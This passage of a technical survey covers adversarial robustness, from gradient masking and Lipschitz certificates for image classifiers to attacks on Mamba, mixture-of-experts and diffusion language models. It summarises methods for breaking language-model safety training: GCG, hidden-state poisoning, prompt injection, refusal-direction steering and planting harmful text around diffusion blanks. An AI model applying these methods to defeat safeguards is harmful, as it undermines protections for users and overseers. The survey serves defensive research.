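To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after the defender had spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted both on logarithmic scales, where a straight line with slope *s* means

$$C_{\text{attack}}=k\,C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to double theirs. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as much, and if the defender uses 100 times as much computation, the attacker needs ten times as much. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so if both sides doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

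Even when the slope is below 1, defending can still take less compute than attacking. The comparison also depends on *k* and on how many inputs are attacked, because the defender trains once while the attacker spends compute on each input. For Pythia on spam, an attack using one-millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as this single attack reduced its success rate to below 10%. A defender facing thousands of attacks could find that worthwhile, even though each further doubling of training compute less than doubles the compute the attacker needs.

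As models grew, the whole line relating attack compute to defence compute moved in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The projection is based on models of up to 12 billion weights and on known attacks. It also leaves out the compute the defender needs to pretrain and run a larger model, which a developer would have to justify on other grounds.

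### Safety training and longer reasoning

The relation between size and robustness was clearest in the refusal task, where GCG succeeded less often against each larger Qwen2.5 chat model. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, since their other experiments showed that larger models learned more from each adversarial example. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of size, because each model had a different size and its own safety training. The smallest model also refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest.

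The effect of size is hard to isolate in commercial chatbots. A newer model is often larger, but its developer has usually changed its safety training too, and may have added separate filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak may fail against it for any of these reasons. Howe and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence from earlier tests. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were generally somewhat harder for human testers to break, but they compared only three sizes. Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with examples of bad behaviour, which often worked better on larger models with room for longer inputs.

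A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computation but adds no weights. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) which suggests that this can reliably improve robustness. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning adds computation to every request, including harmless ones. Measuring the benefit requires varying the reasoning effort of a single model while strengthening the attack. Comparing a reasoning model with an older one that answers immediately would mix the effect of longer reasoning with that of the training that taught the model to reason.

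## Which architectural defences survive stronger attacks?

Researchers have also designed networks to resist attack, and have often reported much larger gains than a new stem or a bigger model brings. Most of these gains disappeared once other researchers built attacks tailored to each design. The main exceptions are networks with a capped Lipschitz constant, whose robustness has been proven, but so far only for small changes to the input.

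### How rounding can stop an attack

Suppose a classifier's first layer rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. To keep the arithmetic simple, take a picture with a single pixel of brightness *x*, and let the score for the correct class be

$$s(x)=5.3-10\,r(x)$$

where *r*(*x*) is the rounded value. The classifier is right when the score is positive. At *x* = 0.52, the layer rounds to 0.5 and the score is 0.3, so the answer is right. At *x* = 0.56, the layer rounds to 0.6 and the score is −0.7, so the answer is wrong. An attacker who may change the pixel by 0.04 can therefore fool the classifier.

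A PGD attack starting at 0.52 won't find this change. It uses the slope of the score, which is −10 times the slope of the rounding function. That function is flat except at its jumps, so the slope at 0.52 is zero and the attack stays there no matter how many steps it runs. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, a tester would wrongly record the picture as robust.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the slope. Treating *r*(*x*) as *x* gives a slope of −10, so the attacker raises the pixel to 0.56, and the real classifier, with rounding, misclassifies the result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced the general version of this method, in which the attacker runs the network unchanged but replaces a layer such as rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

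Randomness inside a network also masks gradients, because a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers overcome this by averaging gradients over many runs.

### The record for image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

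Two of the seven defences changed the network itself, and a third added a layer that randomly resized and padded the image. The other four added a detector or an image-cleaning step to an ordinary classifier.

Thermometer encoding, one of the two changes to the network, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make networks less linear, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. But the encoding works like rounding, and its apparent robustness came from the lack of a usable gradient. The other change, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in each layer. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack, and an attack that averaged the gradient over ten runs reduced accuracy to zero.

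In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences from leading conferences, even though almost all the designers had already tested theirs with adaptive attacks. At least two of the defences changed the classifier's design, while most of the others used detectors, image processing, ensembles or new training losses.

The clearest architectural case was k-Winners-Take-All, an activation function that keeps the largest 10% of a layer's outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image.

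These are the results for three architectural defences at an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy reported by designers | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
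| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training alone gave 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 tests, so adding either design made the network less robust. Adversarial training depends on finding strong attacks, and a network that masks its gradients trains against weak ones. Smooth activation functions make strong attacks easier to find during training, which is partly why they helped ResNet-50.

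This record doesn't rule out effective architectural defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and they say some of the techniques may still have merit.

### A defence from 2024

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a multi-resolution ensemble that appeared robust without adversarial training. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise added. Small classifiers attached to several internal layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest remaining value for each class. This should stop one or two fooled layers from determining the predicted class.

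The designers reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also ran an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat", with no limit on how much it could change the image. The result had cat-like features. Researchers had seen this before in networks that really were robust, so it suggested that gradients were guiding the attack properly.

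In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the ensemble with its designers' public code and strengthened the attack in stages. They used 100 test images and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
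| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped most when Zhang and colleagues made perturbations on a copy of the ensemble that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then applied them to the real ensemble. CrossMax had been masking the gradients, and the layers it combined were not hard to fool. The cat-like images were therefore not reliable evidence of robustness.

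Fort found that a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation allowed changes up to ten times the limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported higher scores for larger, adversarially trained ensembles, but hadn't released those models, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test them.

### Warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five results that suggest an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

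- A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them. Images made on another network lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.
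- An attack with no limit still fails on some images.

Tramèr and colleagues found the last sign in the original tests of a classifier built from three networks. Attacks on MNIST digits failed to bring its accuracy to zero even when they could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every pixel the same grey.

Some researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the checklist misses some cases of gradient masking.

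Zhang and colleagues ran two more checks on the multi-resolution ensemble. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they turned off the randomness. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the limit. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the designers' claims.

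### Letting a computer search for robust designs

Researchers can let a program try many architectures and keep the most robust, instead of inventing a defence themselves. Many of these searches use a shortcut to score their thousands of candidates, because a strong attack takes a lot of computation and adversarial training takes much more.

*NERO-Net* describes an evolutionary search for CNNs on CIFAR-10. In each of 100 generations, the program made four altered versions of the current best network and gave them brief ordinary training. It then scored them on clean accuracy and accuracy under the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Stronger attacks would have reduced almost every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving too few differences to rank them by. The program also had to reject networks that gave nearly every image the same label, since such a network can look robust on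 the few images it gets right.

The search began from an existing network, NSGA-Net. The table compares that network with the best one found, after longer training. *NERO-Net* reports accuracy under attack only for images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so the figures here are converted to a share of all test images.

| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|
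| Ordinary | none | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary | single-step, ℓ∞ | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary | 20-step PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 40% | 34% |
| Adversarial | two of AutoAttack's attacks, ℓ2 | 52% | 60% |

The evolved network gained about seven points against the single-step attack, the search's own measure of success, but the gain vanished when the attacker took 20 steps. After adversarial training, it was six points worse than the network the search started from under ℓ∞, the kind of attack the search had used, and about eight points better under ℓ2. This looks more like a shift in vulnerability than an overall improvement. The comparison may be unfair to the evolved network, which has eight times as many weights and may have needed different training settings.

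Other searches save computation by making adversarial images once, on another network, and testing every candidate on them. *NERO-Net* rightly criticizes this shortcut, because a candidate can score well simply by differing from the network used to make the images. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so a test that uses them can't distinguish a network with 50% robust accuracy from one with 0%.

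Adversarially training networks to derive design rules takes more compute but gives better results. Huang, Lu and colleagues did this with more than 1,200 networks, and the resulting RobustResNets kept their advantage under AutoAttack. Adversarial training makes the architecture's own contribution harder to isolate, but if developers will train the final network adversarially anyway, its robustness after that training is what matters.

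### A guarantee from the Lipschitz constant

All of these results depend on which attacks the testers tried. A network with a known Lipschitz constant, however, comes with a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size.

Take a network that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, which means that its list of class scores never moves farther than its input does. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the winning class's score by *a* and a rival's score by *b*. Then

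$$b-a\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The left-hand inequality holds for any two numbers, and the right-hand one is the Lipschitz condition. The rival can overtake the winner only if *b* − *a* is at least as large as the winner's lead, the margin *M*. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2}$$

can therefore change the label. This length is the certified radius. If the winning class leads by 0.2, the radius is about 0.141, or 36/255, a size that researchers often use in tests. For a network with Lipschitz constant *L*, the radius is *M*/(*L*√2). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the same kind of guarantee for other norms.

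A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, meaning that no change shorter than that could alter its prediction.

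To build such a network, designers limit the constant of every layer, because the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. Designers then train the network with a loss that encourages large margins. Once the network is trained, calculating the radius for an image takes no more computation than classifying it.

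The guarantee is only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and certified at a given radius.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is only an upper bound. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) lists a certified accuracy of 78.1% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 82.3% for a residual network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

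### What the guarantee costs

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the highest certified accuracies so far. They trained the CIFAR-10 network partly on synthetic images and trained a separate ImageNet network for each radius.

| Dataset | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
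| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 72/255 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, certification now reduces clean accuracy only slightly. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in Benz and colleagues' experiments scored 95.6%, three points more than the certified model. On ImageNet, the same design scored 76.5%. Certified models scored about 20 points lower at the smaller radius and 35 points lower at the larger one, even though they had roughly 80 times as many weights.

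The certified radii are also small. Every CIFAR-10 radius in the table is below the usual ℓ2 attack limit of 0.5, or about 128/255. A change of ℓ2 length 36/255, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.65/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image. A guarantee at that radius therefore covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to that size, far below the usual limit of 8/255.

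Adversarially trained networks look much stronger than certified ones on ImageNet. In Croce and Hein's tests, XCiT-S had 72.8% clean accuracy and kept 45.3% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of length 2, twice the larger radius in the table. Part of the difference arises because attacks can miss adversarial examples and so overstate robustness, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound. But the certified networks are probably less accurate under attack too, since at the larger radius even their clean accuracy is below 45.3%.

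Certified robustness reduces accuracy less in larger networks. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made a network four times as wide, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which fitting data smoothly requires many more weights than fitting it without that constraint. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set also raises certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

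A proof also protects a network only if the software computes the radius correctly. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the code of a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common way of estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large.

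### Why ordinary attention has no global bound

A standard transformer can't use this method directly because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A filter multiplies its input by fixed weights, but attention multiplies inputs by each other to decide how to mix them, so large values in some tokens can make the output extremely sensitive to small changes in another token.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this with a case that is easy to work through. Take three tokens with one feature each, valued *t*, *c* and −*c*, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first token's attention to each token depends on the product of their values. At *t* = 0, every product is zero, so the token attends to all three equally and its output is 0. If *t* rises slightly, attention moves towards *c* and away from −*c*, and the output rises at a rate of

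$$\frac{2c^2+1}{3}$$

The rate is 1 when *c* = 1, 67 when *c* = 10, and 6,667 when *c* = 100. No single constant works for every value of *c*.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention's sensitivity has a finite bound when its inputs are bounded, but that bound must cover the worst case in the input range. If it is very large, the certified radius is too small to be useful, even when the network is much less sensitive on real inputs.

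### Transformers with enforced bounds

One solution is to compare tokens by their squared distance instead of their dot product. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on that constant grows with the number of tokens. CertViT, a vision transformer of this kind, reached 75.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 33.1% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its certified accuracy was 2.3%.

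Menon and colleagues replaced attention with shifting. In their model, LipShiFT, each position passes some of its features to its neighbours, which doesn't enlarge differences between inputs. With synthetic training images, LipShiFT reached 73.6% clean and 65.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a residual network with the same number of weights reached 87.0% and 78.1%. Menon and colleagues reduce the computed Lipschitz constant to allow for dropout, the random removal of units in training, and they attribute higher certified accuracy at high dropout rates to this adjustment. LipShiFT's certificates need checking because networks normally classify with dropout switched off, and it is unclear whether the reduced constant is still a valid bound in that case.

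LipNeXt also uses shifts in place of attention. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel can preserve all distances only if it has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a sign change. The best certified results therefore come from networks that have a transformer's general layout but no attention. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

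Adding random noise inside a network can also give a certificate, if designers know how sensitive the preceding layers are. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) tried this at two places in a vision transformer. Noise added just after the image patches became tokens worked as the theory predicts. But when the noise was added after an attention block, training cancelled its effect. Accuracy stayed the same at every noise level, and the noise provided no certificate.

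For language models, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training and modified attention to give it a finite Lipschitz bound. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. The constrained model matched the ordinary one only when its bound was allowed to rise to 10²⁶⁴.

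That number comes from multiplying and adding worst cases layer by layer, so it doesn't mean the model was wildly sensitive. On a sample of text, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues may well have made the model more stable, but a certified radius based on such a bound would be effectively zero.

Even a small bound would not suit attacks on text very well, because replacing one token can move the input a long way. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier that instead certifies how many insertions, deletions or substitutions its answer can withstand. This suits tasks such as spam detection, where the attacker starts from a particular message, but it gives little protection against jailbreaks, where the attacker has no such starting point.

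## Does a different language-model design bring different weaknesses?

Most of the language models discussed so far are transformers that use all their weights for every token and generate text from left to right. In other designs, state space models replace the transformer's attention mechanism, mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and diffusion models fill in text out of order. Some of these changes create new ways to attack a model, but few experiments compare models with similar enough training to show whether a design is weaker overall.

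### A memory of fixed size

A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context, and attention can return to any of them. A state space model such as Mamba instead compresses everything it has read into a state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. This makes long texts cheaper to process. For a single number *h* in the state, the update at token *t* is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t$$

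Here $x_t$ is the new input, $a_t$ is the share of the old value that is kept, and $b_t$ sets how strongly the new input is written in. In Mamba, $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the token. This lets the model "select" or "forget" information, as *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains.

An attacker can exploit this forgetting by planting text that makes the model keep less of what it has stored. If the model keeps 90% of a stored value at each of six tokens, 53% remains. If it keeps 30% each time, only 0.07% remains, and the model can't look back at the original text to recover the rest. Planted text can also draw a transformer's attention away from earlier text, but the record of that text remains available for answering later questions.

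Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested this on Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer from the family that Howe and colleagues used to study model size. The two models have the same number of weights, training data and context length, and neither was fine-tuned. Each prompt contained the abstract of a research paper, a short text meant to overwrite the model's hidden state, six other abstracts, and two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The test used 120 abstracts and seven overwriting texts written in ordinary language.

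Two instruction-tuned models served as further checks. SmolLM3 is a transformer with 3 billion weights. Jamba is a hybrid with 52 billion weights; seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba blocks and the rest use attention. The table shows accuracy, converted back from published scores in which zero is the result expected from guessing.

| Model | Design | No attack | Average under attack | Lowest under attack |
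|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | state space | 62.1% | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-2.8b | transformer | 51.7% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| SmolLM3 | transformer | 100% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Jamba | hybrid | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

Mamba lost 7.6 points on average, which was 62% of its margin over guessing. The loss is probably real, since five of the seven texts had a statistically significant effect when Le Mercier and colleagues pooled four prompt formats. An instruction to forget does not fully explain the loss. In a further test, Mamba lost 7.5 points when a planted sentence described the earlier text as deleted, and it still lost 5.4 when the sentence described that text as kept.

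The comparison with Pythia is much less informative, because Pythia was barely better than guessing without an attack and its score could hardly drop. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3 to answer this objection, and they conclude from its near-perfect scores that architecture explains the difference. But Jamba, which consists mostly of Mamba blocks, was just as stable. Its attention layers may have protected it, or its size and instruction tuning may have. An instruction-tuned Mamba about as large as SmolLM3 would help separate these explanations, but Le Mercier and colleagues know of no openly available one.

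The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token sequences that leave the first layer in almost the same state whether or not any text came before them. But most sequences optimized for this purpose damaged Mamba's answers less than the ordinary-language texts did, so erasing the first layer's state does not fully explain the damage.

They also report a correlation of −0.97 between Mamba's score and the size of the activity in one of its middle layers, across the seven texts and the unattacked prompts. That figure appears to depend on one text's score of zero, which they attribute elsewhere to an error in reading the model's answers. With the corrected scores for Mamba's best prompt format, the correlation is only about −0.1.

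Mamba and Pythia differ in more than their memory. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, traced Mamba's difficulty in matching reversed sequences to a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state. They didn't test attacks, but their result shows that not all of Mamba's weaknesses come from its fixed-size state.

### Hybrids and injected instructions

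Jamba failed completely on one optimized sequence, which contained a special control token. The same sequence reduced Mamba and Pythia to chance-level accuracy, while three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. Because Pythia is a pure transformer, this result can't show that Jamba inherited a weakness from its Mamba blocks.

Prompt injection gives somewhat better evidence. Le Mercier and colleagues compared a plain injected instruction with one placed after text similar to their overwriting texts. The added text raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-weight Llama transformer, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for a 70-billion-weight Llama.

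But the added text combined several components, and one of them, used alone, raised the score by nearly the same proportion for Jamba (0.49 to 0.71) and the larger Llama (0.27 to 0.40). The three models were also trained differently, so Jamba's larger increase may not come from its design.

None of these tests measured refusals. Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b have no safety training, so they have no learned refusals for an attack to break. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that overwriting could make a model lose restrictions given earlier in its prompt, which is plausible if the state holds the only copy of those restrictions. A refusal learned in training is different because it depends on the weights, which planted text can't change.

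### Does routing concentrate refusal in a few experts?

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these with a set of parallel networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_e\,F_e(x)$$

$F_e(x)$ is the output of expert *e*, and $p_e$ is the weight the router gives that output. Many leading models use this mixture-of-experts design. If safety training placed refusal in only a few experts, someone with access to the model's parameters could disable those experts and keep the rest of the model working.

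Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this idea on three open models. They changed each model's internal activity along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. When they calculated this direction from a whole layer, the models answered between 65% and 95% of harmful requests. Calculating it from one expert's output produced 78% of that effect on average. The share fell to 54% when the expert had to come from the same layer and token position as the full-layer direction.

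This shows that a strong refusal signal can be read from one expert, but other experts may carry the same signal. Marbut and colleagues also picked the most effective direction from many candidates. The experts that processed harmful requests unusually often were poor indicators of where the refusal signal was.

Other evidence suggests that routers respond more to the subject of a request than to the decision to refuse. *RASET* (2026) compared the experts a model used when it refused a harmful request and when it complied with the same request, and found them very similar. *RARE* (2026) found the same in a nearly identical test, and also found that changing the request affected which experts were used much more than changing the response did.

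These experiments don't show that mixture-of-experts models are easier to attack than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Marbut and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same full-layer method succeeded more than 75% of the time on dense models, so 65% to 95% on mixture-of-experts models is not clearly worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs directly in *MoE-RBench* and found that the robustness of mixture-of-experts models was sensitive to basic training settings. They also found that, with suitable settings and inference methods, these models could be more reliable than dense ones. Training choices can therefore affect which design looks stronger, as they can with image classifiers.

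### Filling in text out of order

A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, using the text on both sides, and keeps its predictions at a few positions. An attacker who can supply part of the response can therefore put harmful text around the blanks and have the model fill them in. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) introduced an attack of this kind.

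*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack and four others on three diffusion models (LLaDA, its later version LLaDA-1.5, and Dream). It also tested the other four attacks on two models that write from left to right. The table gives attack success rates but omits LLaDA-1.5, whose rates were similar to LLaDA's.

| Model | Plain request | Repeated rewriting | Request nested in another task | Answer already begun | Text around blanks |
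|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (left to right) | 2.5% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 47.5% | not tested |
| Dream (diffusion) | 0.2% | 11.0% | 41.5% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (left to right) | 5.0% | 42.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | not tested |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 14.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |

Qwen2.5 and Dream are the most useful pair to compare, because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. The two models score similarly on the first three attacks, which only change the request. Dream does worse when the attacker supplies the start of the answer, and it is highly vulnerable when the attacker supplies text around blanks for it to fill in. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models built from Qwen2.5's weights inherit much of its internal refusal mechanism. The comparison is still imperfect, because Dream had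 further training.

Jeung and colleagues also varied the order in which LLaDA filled in its answers while keeping the weights fixed, so training can't explain any difference between orders. Across five orders, attacks that used repeated rewriting succeeded 71% to 77% of the time, and attacks that put text around blanks succeeded 77% to 84% of the time. Left-to-right order gave 71% and 81%, so the order makes little difference. The extra weakness comes from the model filling gaps in text that someone else has written.

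### When safety training takes effect

Safety training in left-to-right models mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. In diffusion models it mostly affects the first few steps, even when the tokens fixed in those steps appear later in the text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, showed this by fixing a short agreeing phrase in the response before the model filled in the rest. With the phrase at the start, LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 93.9%. With the phrase three-quarters of the way through, the rate was still 29.7%. In the same tests, Dream's rate rose from 1.9% to 74.1% with the phrase at the start but only to 5.1% with the later phrase, so position matters as well as timing.

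More suitable training removed most of this weakness. Jeung and colleagues trained the models to produce an end-of-text marker at any blank inside a harmful answer, regardless of which other parts were already visible. The average success rate of the five attacks fell from 60.2% to 6.8% for LLaDA and from 40.2% to 2.8% for Dream, and the attack that places text around blanks succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on either model. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding changed little, but LLaDA answered 47.1% of the long, harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 55.7%.

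Ordinary refusal training on harmful requests from the same dataset reduced LLaDA's average attack success rate only to 51.5%. Safety methods designed for left-to-right models therefore seem to work poorly on diffusion models, though this doesn't mean diffusion models can't be made safe. A simplified version of the new method also helped left-to-right models, lowering the average success rate of four attacks from 27.4% to 4.1% on Qwen2.5 and from 33.8% to 15.0% on Llama 3.1.

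He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, argue that diffusion gives some protection of its own. GCG, the gradient-based text attack, succeeded on 16% of requests against a version of LLaDA, compared with about 50% for Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure comes from another paper, and the two models had different training. To explain the gap, He and colleagues assume that each step multiplies the probability of an unsafe answer by a factor $\alpha_t$ below 1. If that probability starts at δ, then after *T* steps

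$$P(\text{unsafe})\le\delta\prod_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With δ = 0.8, 32 steps and a factor of 0.9 at each step, the bound is about 3%. But the design doesn't guarantee that the factors stay below 1. He and colleagues measured a product close to 1 for harmful requests nested inside a harmless task. This attack succeeded 86% of the time on LLaDA and 33% on Dream. Later steps can also remove a refusal. Wang and colleagues found signs of refusal in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers as they were being written, but the model fixed a refusal token in place in only 4.1% of them.

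Answer length may explain part of the disagreement about how safe these models are. Repeated rewriting succeeded on LLaDA 33% of the time in He and colleagues' tests, which limited answers to 128 tokens, and 77.5% of the time in Jeung and colleagues' tests, which allowed 512. Jeung and colleagues also found that repeated rewriting succeeded less often on LLaDA-1.5 when answers were shorter.

A cleaner comparison is feasible. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained a left-to-right transformer and a diffusion transformer on the same data with the same amount of computation. If researchers gave such a pair safety training equally well suited to each model and then attacked both, the results would show how much of the difference in vulnerability comes from the design.

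### Adding image input

Many language models also accept pictures. An encoder, often a vision transformer, turns the picture into vectors that enter the same sequence as the text tokens. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through the encoder and use them to adjust the pixels, as in projected gradient descent on an image classifier. If the model accepts any picture, the attacker does not have to keep the changes within a norm limit.

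If the language model's weights stay the same, adding an image encoder can't make it more robust in the worst case, because every text-only attack still works. Image input should also make successful attacks easier to find, because the attacker no longer has to search through discrete tokens. These are predictions based on how the attacks work, and the size of the effect depends on training. Refusals learned from text may not carry over to image vectors that no text would produce, but safety training on attacked images could reduce this weakness.

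To measure the effect of the design, researchers would need to compare the same language model with and without an image encoder. Both versions would need equally thorough safety training, and the attacker would need the same amount of computation against each. An attacker without access to the model's weights would probably gain less from image input, because perturbations made on one image network often fail on another.

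## Does tokenization make language models easier to attack?

Almost all the language models discussed so far receive text through a tokenizer. This creates a weakness, because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways, and a safety-trained model may refuse a request split one way but answer it when it is split another way. Training can remove most of this weakness without changing the tokenizer. Models that read raw bytes avoid it and handle misspellings better, but there is no good evidence yet that they are harder to attack in general.

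### One text, many splits

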